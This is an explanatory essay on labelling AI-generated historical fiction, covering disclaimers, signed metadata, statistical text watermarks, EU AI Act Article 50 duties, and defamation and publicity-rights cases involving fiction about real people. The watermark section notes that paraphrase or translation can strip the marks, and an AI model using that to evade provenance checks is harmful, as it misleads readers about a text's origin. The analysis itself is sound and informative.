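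The Alliance's voluntary guidelines encourage filmmakers to use primary sources where they can, as The Hollywood Reporter India's *As Documentary Producers Release Guidelines for Generative AI, a Multi-Year Initiative Begins* reports. When filmmakers generate material, the guidelines recommend telling the audience, for example with text on screen or a distinctive frame around the image, and naming the AI tools in the credits. They also recommend that the production keep a cue sheet, a log of each generated item with details such as the tool and the prompt. A copied clip keeps its on-screen text unless somebody crops it out, but it loses the credits and the cue sheet.

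Filmmakers may need to say exactly what the AI made. Producers Guild of America's *Tool Kit Archival Producers Alliance* (2025) describes how the director Haley Watson wanted a person called Jaime to read from old diaries. Hormone treatment had changed Jaime's voice since then, so Watson used an AI voice generator to recreate the earlier voice, with Jaime involved throughout. The words were Jaime's own. In the White House's Adams video, by contrast, both the voice and the slogan about facts and feelings were false. The label "AI-generated voice" would be accurate for either, but viewers would not learn from it whether the words were real.

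### Signed metadata

Software can also attach labels for other software to read. These can be stored as metadata, which is information in a file that is not normally displayed with its contents. The main standard for signed file metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC.

When a program makes or edits a file, it can write statements about what it did, such as which tool it used and whether a trained model generated the image. It then calculates a hash of the file's contents, a short string that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the contents, and signs the statements and the hash with a private cryptographic key. A reader's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature against the signer's certificate, and warns the reader if something doesn't match.

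A valid signature shows that the holder of that certificate made those statements about that exact file. It does not guarantee that the statements are true, much less that the file's contents are. If a museum photographs a forged Adams letter with a signing camera, the metadata will correctly record that the photograph is genuine, even though the letter is forged.

Signed metadata is hard to fake but easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and many websites and programs strip metadata when they process an upload. A PDF of the Adams letter could carry a signed statement that a model wrote it, but someone who pastes a paragraph into an email copies only the characters. Without the signature, the text looks the same as the many honest texts that were never signed.

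### Watermarks in text

A statistical watermark is part of the wording, so it can survive pasting. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known design in 2023. Before the model picks each token, the program uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured tokens, then makes the favoured ones slightly more likely. The division changes at every step, so a reader notices nothing, but a long passage contains more favoured tokens than chance would produce.

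A detector with the key repeats the divisions and counts the favoured tokens. It then calculates how far the count is above what chance predicts:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, g is how many of them are favoured, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that the program favours each time. Suppose γ is one half and the sample Adams letter, which is just long enough to test, has 100 tokens, 75 of them favoured. Then z is 5, and unmarked text would score that high less than once in three million tries.

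A single sentence is too short for reliable watermark detection. "I cannot tell whether our Children will thank us" has about ten tokens. If eight are favoured, the z-score is only 1.9, and chance alone would produce eight or more about once in 18 tries, so a website that flagged sentences on that evidence would wrongly flag many written by people.

Rewording also weakens the watermark, because each replaced word removes evidence and can change the division used for the words after it. Thorough paraphrase or translation can remove the watermark entirely. The method is also weak where the model has little choice of words, as when it quotes a real document exactly. Google watermarks text from its Gemini models with SynthID, which uses a different procedure to choose words but has much the same limits.

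Like an "AI-generated" label, a watermark indicates only how somebody produced a text. An invented letter that a person wrote would carry no watermark, nor would the speech Ted Perry wrote for Chief Seattle or the diary Herbert Mayes made up for Horatio Alger. Neither a watermark nor signed metadata shows by itself that a quotation is invented.

The C2PA standard lets signers add their own statements to a file's metadata, so a writing tool could record "Adams did not write this letter" there. Someone would have to supply the statement, though, and it would disappear as easily as the rest of the metadata.

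### What EU law requires

The European Union now requires several of these labels under Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The grace period for companies to start marking the output of systems already on the market ended on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The EU amended the Act in July through a regulation that Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) summarises. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the long postponement in that regulation is for high-risk AI systems, a separate category.

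Three duties in Article 50 matter for historical fiction:

| Duty | Who has it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable marking, with a means of detection | The provider of the AI system | Generated or altered text, images, audio and video |
| Visible or audible disclosure of deepfakes | A professional user | Images, audio and video that could pass as authentic |
| Clear labelling of some published text | A professional user | Text informing the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility |

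The marking duty makes no exception for fiction, so it covers the Adams letter even if a novelist asked for the letter. Providers may use metadata, watermarks, other techniques or a combination. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that the marks should withstand common alterations and deliberate attacks as far as is technically feasible. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

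Readers may not see these marks. The guidelines require a provider to make detection available to people who choose to check a piece of content, so a reader who has no doubts about an Adams letter will not find the mark. The Act does not require websites that only pass content on to preserve the marks, although the European Commission strongly encourages them to.

The guidelines also count AI translation as a minor alteration that needs no mark, unlike AI summaries and substantial rewriting. So if someone puts the invented Adams letter through a translation program, the French version needs no mark, and the original watermark probably won't survive. The Voltaire saying seemed better documented once a French version was circulating, and the same could happen to the letter without anyone breaking the law.

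The deepfake duty doesn't apply to plain text. It could apply to a generated picture of the letter in Adams's handwriting, which a reader might take for a scan from an archive. A video of Adams reading the letter aloud is less likely to qualify, because the test depends partly on what the audience expects, and nobody expects authentic footage from 1776. The words in the video could still mislead people, but the test covers only whether the video itself seems authentic.

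Makers of deepfakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works must still disclose them, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Mondaq's *Part 2 AI Act Articles 50(3) and 50(4) transparency obligations*, which discusses the draft guidelines, stresses the word "evidently" and infers that ambiguous works don't get this allowance. A feature film about the Continental Congress should qualify easily, but a realistic image of a letter posted by itself on a history page probably wouldn't.

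Whether published text must be labelled depends on its purpose. A novel isn't published to inform the public about current affairs, so the letter inside it needs no visible label. An AI-written article that quotes the letter as genuine might need one, since matters of public interest include debatable cultural developments. The publisher can omit the label if someone with relevant knowledge reviews the substance and someone holds editorial responsibility. Spell-checking doesn't count as review. Even a proper review can miss false quotations, as Steven Rosenbaum's book still contained some after five rounds of editing.

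Neither disclosure duty applies to people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a hobbyist who posts an invented Adams letter on a page of holiday quotations breaks no rule in Article 50. A novelist who writes for a living counts as a professional and doesn't qualify for this exemption. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

The Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026 to help companies comply. Independent experts drew it up (Munch, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026), and it sets out practical steps for marking, detection and visible labelling. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) includes the "AI-generated" icons that the Commission has proposed. The Commission has assessed the code as adequate, so companies that sign can rely on it to show that they comply. Those that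 don't sign must show it some other way and may face more requests for information. Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point anyway (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling AI-Generated*, 2026).

### Copying the Adams letter

Suppose the novelist's letter has every label described so far. It has the heading "Invented letter" above it, an author's note below it, and the date line "Philadelphia, 2 July 1776, at night (imagined)" inside it. The file has signed metadata, and the model has watermarked the words. The table shows the likely result of four ordinary kinds of copying.

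| Label | Whole letter pasted as plain text | One sentence pasted | Screenshot of the letter | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer above | Easily left out | Lost | Kept if it is in the picture | Kept only if copied too |
| Note below | Easily left out | Lost | Often cut off | Kept only if copied too |
| "Imagined" in the date line | Kept unless someone deletes it | Lost | Kept | Usually kept |
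| Signed metadata | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Watermark | Kept, if the letter is long enough | Too little text to detect | Detectable after someone transcribes it | Mostly lost |

When someone copies the whole letter, the mark in the date line is the label most likely to survive. A person who leaves out a disclaimer may just have started selecting at "Philadelphia", but removing "(imagined)" takes a deliberate edit. Historians cite letters by date, so anyone citing this one has to look at the line that marks it as imaginary. The word weakens the story a little, since Adams would never have written it, and a novelist may accept it in a draft but remove it from the printed book.

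No label reliably survives when someone pastes a single sentence. A copy of the sentence about the children's thanks loses the disclaimer, the date line, the note and the metadata, and it is too short to carry the watermark. People usually copy only a name with a quotation, so the best place for a label is the attribution. "The John Adams of a novel" is clumsy but clear. A title alone may not be enough, because a line from the musical credited to "John Adams, *1776*" would look like a real quotation with its year.

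A provider could also recognise a copied sentence by keeping a record of what its model wrote. The AI Act's examples of marking techniques include logging and fingerprinting, in which software compares a text with stored records of earlier output. An exact search could find even a short sentence if its wording was unusual. But the provider would have to keep some trace of private conversations, and the European Commission says that marking and detection must comply with data protection law. A match would again show only that the model had produced the sentence, possibly while quoting the real Adams.

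A label's position also affects whether it gets copied. If the model writes "Here is a fictional letter" in its reply but puts the letter in a separate document, a user who copies the document won't copy the label. The model should put the label inside the document, directly next to the text.

### Choices that need no label

A single sentence easily loses its labels, and the simplest way for a writer to reduce the risk is to paraphrase instead of inventing a quotation. "He told Abigail about the vote and complained that he was hungry" gives the reader the scene but no words to copy onto a quotations page. The claim that Adams wrote home that night could still be copied as fact, so paraphrase is better at preventing false quotations than false dates.

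The model can also leave out false archive references. Few novels would suffer if an invented letter had no volume, page number or collection. If the plot depends on a document in an archive, the novelist can invent the archive too, so that nobody writes to a real one asking for the document.

Maxims are harder to give up. The sentence about the children's thanks could circulate as a quotation because it is short, general and makes sense without the scene. "The Candle is down to its last Inch and I must stop" sounds as much like a tired man writing at night, but it depends too much on the scene to be quoted that way. Where the scene needs a memorable line about independence, the model can take one from Adams's genuine letters. People who copy that line will at least be quoting him, even if they get the date wrong.

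These choices limit what a novelist can do, and a novel in which no historical figure said anything memorable would be dull. They make the most sense for the few passages that someone might copy, and a model can suggest them without insisting. In this scene, Adams could sit down to write to Abigail and fall asleep over the blank page. The next chapter could open with the letter he really wrote the next morning.

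## When fiction about a living person is defamation

Defamation is a false statement of fact about an identifiable person that harms that person's reputation. A living person can sue over an invented scene that meets this definition, but nobody can sue over what a novelist makes John Adams say. Some writers have lost defamation cases even though they changed the person's name and called the work a novel.

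### What a plaintiff has to prove

The rules vary between American states, but Gieler, in *Fact or Fiction*, lists what plaintiffs generally have to show. The statement must have reached at least one other person, which any published story does. The remaining requirements are harder to apply to fiction:

1. **Identification.** Someone could reasonably recognise the plaintiff. A writer who uses the real name has settled this point, and one who changes it may leave enough details to give the person away.
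2. **A statement of fact.** The audience would take the scene as a report of something that happened.
3. **Falsity.** Invented scenes are usually false, but minor errors don't count if the substance is true.
4. **Harm.** An invented crime damages a reputation, while an invented supper does not.
5. **Fault.** A private person usually has to prove only carelessness. A public figure has to prove "actual malice".

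Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), actual malice has meant that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, which has little to do with spite. The US Supreme Court wanted to protect newspapers that make honest mistakes about officials, and it was not addressing novelists. A reporter who gets a fact wrong usually believed it, but a novelist who invents a bribe knows it didn't happen.

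### The princess in the Rasputin film

In 1916 Prince Felix Youssoupoff helped murder Grigori Rasputin, the self-styled holy man who had great influence over Russia's last empress. A 1932 Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer (MGM) film turned the prince into the fictional Prince Chegodieff. According to The Law Project's *Case Summary*, the film links Chegodieff with a Princess Natasha, whom Rasputin rapes. Youssoupoff's wife, Princess Irina, sued MGM in London.

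MGM replied that Natasha was fictional. A jury awarded the princess £25,000, and the Court of Appeal upheld the award in July 1934. The Otago Daily Times's *Rasputin Film Appeal* (1934) reports that, according to Lord Justice Scrutton, the jury identified Natasha as the princess because MGM's own description of the film said a few of the characters were still alive.

The company also argued that saying a woman was raped doesn't discredit her. Scrutton said he had no language to express his opinion of that argument. According to the case summary *Youssoupoff v MGM Pictures*, Lord Justice Slesser reasoned that a statement can be defamatory if it makes people shun or avoid someone.

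The princess had threatened about 250 more lawsuits against theatres that showed the film. MGM settled in August, apologised and promised to publish a statement that Natasha was purely fictional. *Record Damages Paid*, a newspaper report of the settlement, gives one estimate of the payment as more than £100,000 and another as £55,000. Film historians often trace the standard "all characters are fictitious" notice to this case.

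### English law since then

In the English case *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a newspaper sketch described a churchwarden called Artemus Jones enjoying himself at Dieppe with a woman who wasn't his wife. The newspaper said it had made the man up, but a real barrister had the same name, and his friends thought the sketch was about him. The barrister won, and the House of Lords held that the newspaper's intentions did not matter.

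A plaintiff in England still doesn't have to prove fault or falsity. The defendant has to prove that the statement was substantially true, and a writer who invented the scene can rarely do that. The Defamation Act 2013 made it harder to sue by requiring serious harm to reputation. Under an older act, a publisher who defamed somebody unknowingly can offer a correction and compensation, and can use the offer as a defence if the plaintiff refuses.

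The film *The Lost King* (2022) dramatises the search for Richard III's grave and includes a University of Leicester official, Richard Taylor, under his own name. In 2024 a High Court judge ruled that the film's portrayal of Taylor was defamatory, and the following year the film's makers settled and paid damages. Richard III, whose character writers have attacked for five centuries, could not have sued. Historical fiction often includes living people, such as archaeologists, biographers and descendants, and they are the ones a writer or a model needs to be careful with.

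### A therapist in a novel

The best-known American case about a novel is *Bindrim v. Mitchell*, in which Kingsley (1979) wrote the majority opinion for a California appeals court. Paul Bindrim, a psychologist, ran "nude marathons", group therapy sessions where participants undressed. Gwen Davis Mitchell, a bestselling novelist, joined one after promising not to write about it. She later published *Touching*, a novel about a similar session led by a Dr Simon Herford.

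Mitchell had changed the therapist's name, profession and looks. The novel's therapist, Herford, is a psychiatrist and a "fat Santa Claus type" with long white hair, whereas Bindrim was clean-shaven. But Bindrim had recorded his sessions, and the tapes showed how closely the novel followed them. In one recording, he gently suggested that a minister's wife might come to a session, while in the novel Herford tells the minister in obscene terms to drag her there.

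The court asked whether a reasonable reader would understand Herford to be Bindrim "acting as described". It rejected the defence that readers of a novel can never take its characters' behaviour as fact, and deferred to the jury, which had found for Bindrim. Mitchell and her publisher, Doubleday, together owed him $50,000, and Doubleday owed another $25,000 in punitive damages.

Presiding Justice Files dissented, noting that only three witnesses besides Bindrim had identified him as Herford. All three had taken part in or watched his sessions, and they recognised him from the therapy. Files also objected that Bindrim's case used Herford's similarities to him as identification and the differences as false statements about him. On that reasoning, a novelist who changes a character to protect somebody also creates evidence of libel. This is a serious objection, and it applies to composite characters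 too.

Kingsley accepted that readers would expect invention in one situation, when the facts are unknown. *Hicks v. Casablanca Records* (1978) concerned a novel and film about Agatha Christie's unexplained disappearance in 1926. The court found that no reasonable reader would take the episode as more than the author's imaginative explanation of events "about which no actual facts were known". Gaps in the evidence may therefore protect a writer in court, although they also make an invention harder to refute.

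### When the author knows it is false

Bindrim was a public figure, so he had to prove actual malice. The majority found malice because Mitchell had attended the session, knew what Bindrim had really said, and wrote something else. Kingsley added that she may only have wanted to be colourful. Files, dissenting, thought it "absurd to infer malice because the fiction is false" when a book is openly a novel.

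Files made the stronger argument. If knowing that a scene is invented were enough to meet the hardest requirement in American defamation law, almost every novelist who portrayed a recognisable public figure would meet it by writing fiction. Even novelists who made no mistakes would then have less protection than careless reporters.

A later California court agreed with much of this in *De Havilland v. FX Networks* (2018). The film star Olivia de Havilland sued over *Feud*, a television series about the rivalry between Bette Davis and Joan Crawford. In the series, an actress playing de Havilland gives an interview that never took place and calls her sister, Joan Fontaine, a "bitch". De Havilland's claims were for false light, a privacy claim closely related to defamation, and for the use of her name and likeness.

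The court threw out the whole case. It reasoned that viewers of docudramas expect invented scenes and conversations, and that giving an interview isn't disgraceful. De Havilland had also publicly called her sister a "Dragon Lady", so the insult wasn't far from the truth. The court also held that writing fiction about a real person can't by itself amount to actual malice. If the damaging message is only implied, the plaintiff must show that the makers meant to convey it. This is a more sensible test for fiction because it depends on the impression the writer wanted to leave.

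### Altered quotations

The "Dragon Lady" point resembles the rule in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), in which the Supreme Court considered when an altered quotation is false. Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, complained that the journalist Janet Malcolm had quoted him as saying things he never said, including that colleagues saw him as an "intellectual gigolo". The court pointed out that a made-up quotation can harm the person quoted by reporting a false fact or by making them look bad for having said it.

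The court nevertheless decided that deliberately changing someone's words doesn't amount to knowing falsehood unless the change materially alters the meaning. It also noted that quotation marks don't always mean the words are exact, and that readers may understand them differently in a work that is openly docudrama or historical fiction. A jury later found for Malcolm.

Historians could not accept this standard. Evelyn Beatrice Hall's famous sentence about defending free speech may well summarise Voltaire's attitude fairly, and if he were alive, attributing it to him would probably pass the test in *Masson*. It would still be a misquotation, because Hall wrote it. A model that followed only defamation law could improve a living politician's words as long as it kept their meaning.

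### One false line about chess

In the last episode of Netflix's drama *The Queen's Gambit*, set at a fictional Moscow tournament in 1968, a commentator compares the invented heroine with Nona Gaprindashvili, a real Georgian player. He says that Gaprindashvili is the female world champion "and has never faced men". By 1968, she had played dozens of men. The novel behind the series correctly mentioned that she had met the Russian grandmasters many times.

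Gaprindashvili sued, and a federal court in California allowed her claim to proceed, as Proskauer's *Motions Denied* explains. Netflix's *Notice of Appeal* (2022) dates the order to 27 January 2022. The parties settled in September, so no jury decided the case.

One sentence was enough because it used a real name and made a claim that anybody could check. The commentator's remark is the kind of background detail that realistic writers borrow from history to make an invented story convincing. John Searle would have called it a mistake, like sending Sherlock Holmes to Paddington by an impossible route. Viewers generally expect dialogue to be invented, but that doesn't help much here because they have no reason to doubt a passing remark about a chess champion.

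Models are prone to this sort of error. When a user asks for a scene set in the 1960s, the model may add a line about a little-known real person who is still alive, which the user didn't ask for and doesn't think to check.

### *Baby Reindeer*

*Baby Reindeer* was originally a stage play by the Scottish comedian Richard Gadd about a woman who stalked him. The play was presented as "based on a true story". The first episode of Netflix's television version, released on 11 April 2024, opened with the words "This is a true story". The credits of each episode carried a notice that some characters, incidents and dialogue "have been fictionalized for dramatic purposes", according to First Amendment Watch's *Attorney Richard Roth on the Defamation Lawsuit Over Netflix’s ‘Baby Reindeer’*, but Netflix told readers of its companion website that the story was true.

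Viewers searched for the real "Martha", the stalker in the series. Reavis Page Jump's *Netflix's "Baby Reindeer" Prances Its Way Into Court On Defamation Claims* (2024) describes how they found Fiona Harvey, a 58-year-old Scottish woman whose old posts to Gadd contained phrases that the series repeated word for word. Harvey then identified herself on television as the woman Martha was based on and denied stalking Gadd.

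Fiona Harvey sued Netflix for $170 million in June 2024 over *Baby Reindeer*. In the series, Martha, the character based on her, has two convictions for stalking and spends five years in prison. Martha also sexually assaults Richard Gadd's character, gouges his eyes and waits outside his home for up to 16 hours a day. Harvey has reportedly never been convicted of stalking. The A.V. Club's *Netflix still trying, failing to make its Baby Reindeer lawsuit go away* notes that Netflix executives later clarified that she had been subject to a court order.

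Netflix tried to end the case early under California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets a court dismiss a suit over speech on a public issue unless the plaintiff shows a probability of winning. In a sworn declaration supporting the company, Gadd said his stage shows were "emotionally true" but dramatised people and events. On 27 September 2024, Judge R. Gary Klausner let the defamation claim go ahead.

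In *Based on a (NOT) True Story*, the entertainment lawyers Hervey and Lincenberg (2024) go through the ruling. Harvey and Martha are both Scottish lawyers living in London, about 20 years older than Gadd. Hundreds of people might fit that description, but Klausner thought it very likely that only Harvey had also been in a newspaper for allegedly stalking a lawyer and had written to Gadd on social media. Hervey and Lincenberg found this part of the ruling thin, but the ruling shows how a few accurate details, each harmless by itself, can combine to identify a person.

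Klausner then considered whether viewers would take the series as fact. Netflix could cite *Khodorkovskaya v. Gay*, a 2021 decision in favour of a play whose audience could hardly have mistaken it for a report. Klausner found the dramatic devices in *Baby Reindeer* far tamer than the play's stuffed tigers and ghosts, and noted that the series' opening words invited the audience "to accept the statements as fact". He also rejected the argument that the story was close enough to the truth. According to TheWrap, he wrote that stalking is very different from being convicted of it. CNN (2024) quotes his similar distinction between shoving someone and gouging their eyes.

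Harvey counted as a public figure in this dispute, so she needed evidence of actual malice. Klausner found some evidence of it in the change from "based on a true story" to "This is a true story". *The Sunday Times* had reported that Netflix insisted on the stronger wording despite Gadd's concerns. If so, the company may have recklessly disregarded the truth. This reasoning avoids the difficulty in *Bindrim* because the fault lies in presenting an invention as fact, not in inventing it. But the evidence was weak, and Hervey wondered how a newspaper article had got into the case.

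CNN reports that Klausner also let Harvey's claim for emotional distress proceed but dismissed her claims for negligence and violation of her right of publicity (the right to control commercial use of one's identity), and her request for punitive damages. He decided only that she had a case to argue, and no court has found that Netflix defamed her.

Netflix appealed, and the court paused the case from 3 October 2024 (PacerMonitor docket, 2024). FIRE, a free-speech group, filed a brief supporting Netflix the following March (FIRE, *Harvey v. Netflix*, 2025). In October 2025, the same appeals court ruled in another case that defendants can no longer appeal immediately when a judge denies an anti-SLAPP motion (Turner, Laidman and colleagues, 2025).

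That ruling is probably why the appeal failed. In October 2026 the appeals court said it lacked jurisdiction and told Netflix to withdraw the appeal or explain why the court should hear it, according to The A.V. Club. The court expressed no view on whether the series is defamatory.

Harvey filed a new version of her complaint in early November. It is 20 pages longer and includes information that emerged after the original suit (Patton, 2026, *‘Baby Reindeer’ Defamation Suit Reopens After Martha Inspiration Amends Complaint*). In it, she accuses Netflix of knowing the story was fictional and asks the court to revive some of the dismissed claims (Law360, *Netflix Faces Revamped 'Baby Reindeer' Defamation Suit*). A federal judge has scheduled a jury trial for May 2027 (C21Media, *US judge sets May trial date for $150m Baby Reindeer defamation case*).

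### Claims of truth and disclaimers

Netflix defeated the law firm Mossack Fonseca's suit over a film with a similar closing notice, but that film opened with the vaguer "Based on actual secrets". MediaLawLetter's *Defamation Lawsuit against Baby Reindeer Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2025) reports that the judge in Harvey's case found that the opening card outweighed the notice in the credits. Hervey and Lincenberg thought Netflix would have had an entirely different result without the claim of truth. They also advised changing more of Martha's traits, for example by making her Australian or an accountant.

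A disclaimer affects what a reasonable viewer would believe, so it lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. The judge in Gaprindashvili's case, whom Gieler quotes, wrote that a disclaimer doesn't "give the filmmaker license to defame a person". *Based on a True Story*, an essay on the Harvey case, argues that once viewers have experienced a story as true, a disclaimer at the end seems like a technicality.

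The experiments on readers mostly support that argument. Students who knew they were watching feature films still gave the films' errors as historical fact a week later, though courts have assumed that people who know they are watching a docudrama will discount its inventions. That assumption is reasonable for dialogue, since few viewers think a screenwriter had a transcript, but weaker for events such as a prison sentence.

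Falsely claiming that a story is true is also the easiest of these risks to avoid. Gieler points out that film-makers benefit from the claim because audiences connect more easily with a true story. The film *Fargo* opens with the same claim as *Baby Reindeer*, but its characters are invented, so there was nobody for viewers to track down. A model should not write "This is a true story" above an invented scene about a living person, even for style, unless the work makes the pretence obvious.

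### Who is liable when a model writes the scene

A novelist who asks a model for a scene in which a named senator takes a bribe, and then publishes it, is in much the same position as Mitchell. Using a model is no defence, because the novelist chose to publish the scene and knew the bribe was invented.

The developer's position is less clear. It has sent the scene only to the user, and one reader can be enough for publication. But the user asked for an invented scene and doesn't believe it, and a falsehood can hardly damage someone's reputation with a person who knows it is false. In *Bindrim*, the judges removed the part of the original award that concerned Mitchell's communication with an acquaintance, Eleanor Hoover, because Hoover already knew what had happened at the session.

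*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), decided by a state court in Georgia, had a similar weakness. A journalist, Fred Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as accused of embezzlement. Riehl soon established that this was wrong and never published it. The court ruled for OpenAI on several grounds:

- Given ChatGPT's warnings about errors and what Riehl knew, a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the statement as fact.
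- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that it acted with actual malice.
- He had suffered no damage for which he could recover money.

Other plaintiffs have had stronger cases. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI-written search summary containing the false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River said it had lost customers as a result. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over chatbot responses that linked him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and Meta settled within months. He later sued Google too.

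None of these suits settles how the law treats requested fiction, because they all concern false answers to people who wanted facts. A developer sued over a novel could argue that its user understood the scene as fiction, which is a better defence than a general warning about mistakes. But the developer could not call the bribe an accident, because the model invented it on request. *Walters* also offers little guidance on a case where thousands of later readers never saw the chat or its warnings.

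Fault is particularly hard to assess because actual malice depends on what somebody knew or doubted, and in most cases nobody at the company has read the scene. A court could look at the user's knowledge, at how the company designed the model, or at whether anyone had warned the company. *Bindrim* is a precedent for considering a warning. Doubleday was not liable to Bindrim for the hardback, because Mitchell had assured it that nobody could identify her characters. It became liable when it allowed a paperback edition after Bindrim's lawyer had written to say that Bindrim was Herford. By analogy, a developer would be much easier to sue if it ignored a complaint and its model kept presenting the bribe to other people as fact.

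The developer may also have a defence under Section 230, a provision of a 1996 American law that protects online services from liability for information that somebody else provides. It plainly covers a website where the novelist posts the scene, but it applies much less clearly to the model's developer, because the user supplied only the request and the developer's own system wrote the scene.

In England, the developer could not rely on its lack of fault in the same way, but the senator would have to show serious harm, which a scene in one private chat is unlikely to cause. If the novelist published the scene, a court might also have to decide whether the developer counts as an author. The Defamation Act 1996, written long before language models existed, defines an author as the originator of a statement but excludes people who did not intend anyone to publish it.

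The parties can also try to divide the cost by contract. Goodale (1980) reports in *Stranger Than Fiction* that after losing to Bindrim, Doubleday sued Mitchell on the ground that she had delivered a libellous book. An AI company could similarly try to recover its losses from a user if its terms of use allowed this. Such terms would not stop the senator from suing either of them.

### The senator and the Adams letter

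The senator's bribe and the letter of 2 July 1776 are both inventions about named politicians, but they carry very different risks:

| | Senator's bribe | Adams's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Is the person alive? | Yes | No, he died in 1826 |
| Does the scene damage a reputation? | Yes, it alleges a crime | No |
| Could a copied passage pass as fact? | Possibly, especially as a fake news report or confession | Easily |
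| Who is likely to correct it? | The senator, journalists and possibly a court | Historians, if they notice it |

Defamation law gives a writer good reason to be careful with the senator, but not with Adams. It also doesn't discourage flattering lies about the senator, such as an invented speech against corruption, because praise doesn't harm a reputation. Yet that speech could easily end up on a page of quotations. A model that considered only legal risk would therefore miss most of the inventions that get into the factual record.

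Labelling the bribe scene as fiction helps but isn't enough. The safest way to keep the scene is to invent the senator. Changing only the name won't do, as *Youssoupoff* and *Bindrim* show, so the model should also change the state, the career and any scandal that readers would recognise, and it can explain why. If the plot needs the real senator, the model can stick to conduct that reliable sources have documented, or write satire so absurd that nobody could take it as fact.

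A novelist may have good reasons to refuse those changes. Political fiction about living people has a long history, and in the United States a public figure would still have to prove actual malice. But the model should not write the bribe as a realistic news report, leaked memo or signed confession that could circulate without the rest of the novel. Such a document would look like evidence of a crime, and the senator would have to convince people that it was fiction.

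## What law and ethics give the dead

In England, and generally in the United States, defamation law doesn't protect the reputation of someone who has died. A novelist could have John Adams take a bribe on the night of 2 July 1776, and nobody could sue for defaming him. Relatives can sue only if a statement also damages their own reputations, as it might if the novel said that Adams's living descendants were hiding the money.

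Courts treat reputation as personal, so the right to defend it ends at death. In England, even a defamation claim already under way normally ends if the claimant dies before the verdict. Letting descendants sue would also be impractical, because the person who knew most about the events couldn't testify, and an English historian would have to prove the truth of claims about things no living witness remembers. Few publishers would then risk a frank biography.

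The rule is hard on recently bereaved families. The parents of Diane Watson, a Glasgow schoolgirl murdered in 1991, objected to what newspapers had written about her and campaigned to change it. The Scottish government consulted on a change in 2011, but the new defamation law Scotland passed in 2021 kept the rule.

### The *Mephisto* decision

German courts have protected the dead against a novel, Klaus Mann's *Mephisto*. Mann published it in Amsterdam in 1936, while in exile from the Nazis. Its main character, Hendrik Höfgen, is an ambitious actor who makes his career under Nazi rule. Mann modelled him on his former brother-in-law, Gustaf Gründgens, who was famous for playing Mephistopheles in Goethe's *Faust*. Mann also invented details, including Höfgen's masochistic relationship with a Black dancer.

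Gründgens died in 1963, and his adopted son, Peter Gorski, sued to stop a West German edition. Mann had included a note saying that his characters were types and not portraits. A Hamburg appeal court first let the publisher sell the book with a preface that stressed the role of imagination, then banned it in 1966.

The Federal Constitutional Court considered the ban in 1971 and held that the state's duty to protect human dignity continues after death and can limit artistic freedom, even though the constitution guarantees that freedom in strong terms. The judges split three to three on whether the ban was constitutional, which left it in force. Erwin Stein, dissenting, objected that the lower courts had compared Höfgen with the real Gründgens as if they were checking a biography. His objection is good and close to John Searle's point that a novelist only pretends to make assertions.

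The court also accepted that the need for protection fades as memory of the dead person fades. Two centuries after his death, this rule would probably give Adams little or no protection. In practice, the ban didn't last. Another publisher issued *Mephisto* in 1981, nobody went to court, and it became a bestseller.

The German courts objected to Mann's inventions because they were degrading. Like defamation law, German law's protection of the dead does little about flattering inventions. It would do little, for example, about a novel that made Gründgens a secret hero of the resistance.

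### Publicity rights in California and New York

American heirs have a different kind of claim, based on the right of publicity. Each state has its own version. Georgia's Supreme Court recognised one that survives death in 1982, in a case that Martin Luther King Jr.'s heirs and the King Center brought against a company selling plastic busts of him. California and New York have detailed statutes:

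| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| How long it lasts after death | 70 years | 40 years |
| Whom it covers | People whose identity had commercial value when they died or because they died, going back to deaths in 1915 | People who were domiciled in New York and died on or after 29 May 2021 |
| What heirs mainly control | Use on products and in advertising | Use on products and in advertising |
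| Expressive works | Exempts books, plays, films and similar works, apart from some digital replicas | Has similar exemptions, also with separate rules for digital replicas |

Because of these exemptions, a novelist can write about a dead film star without asking the estate. A company that prints the star's name and a quotation on a mug needs permission whether the quotation is genuine or invented, because these statutes regulate who profits from an identity.

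California and New York have added rules for digital replicas, which are realistic computer-generated versions of a person's voice or appearance. Since January 2025, California has required the heirs' consent to use a replica of a dead celebrity in a film or sound recording, with minimum damages of $10,000 for violations. The rule exempts historical and biographical portrayals with "some degree of fictionalization", unless the makers intend to create, and do create, the false impression of an authentic recording. New York's original rule covered replicas of dead performers and let producers avoid liability with a conspicuous disclaimer. The state amended it in December 2025 to strengthen the heirs' right of consent.

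### The NO FAKES bill and Denmark's proposal

A bill in Congress would create a national right of this kind. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced in May, would give every individual, "living or dead", control over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. The right would last ten years after death. Heirs could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years in total, if they showed that they had recently made or authorised public use of the person's voice or likeness. Heirs who license a relative's likeness for advertisements could therefore keep control for decades longer than heirs who allow no public use.

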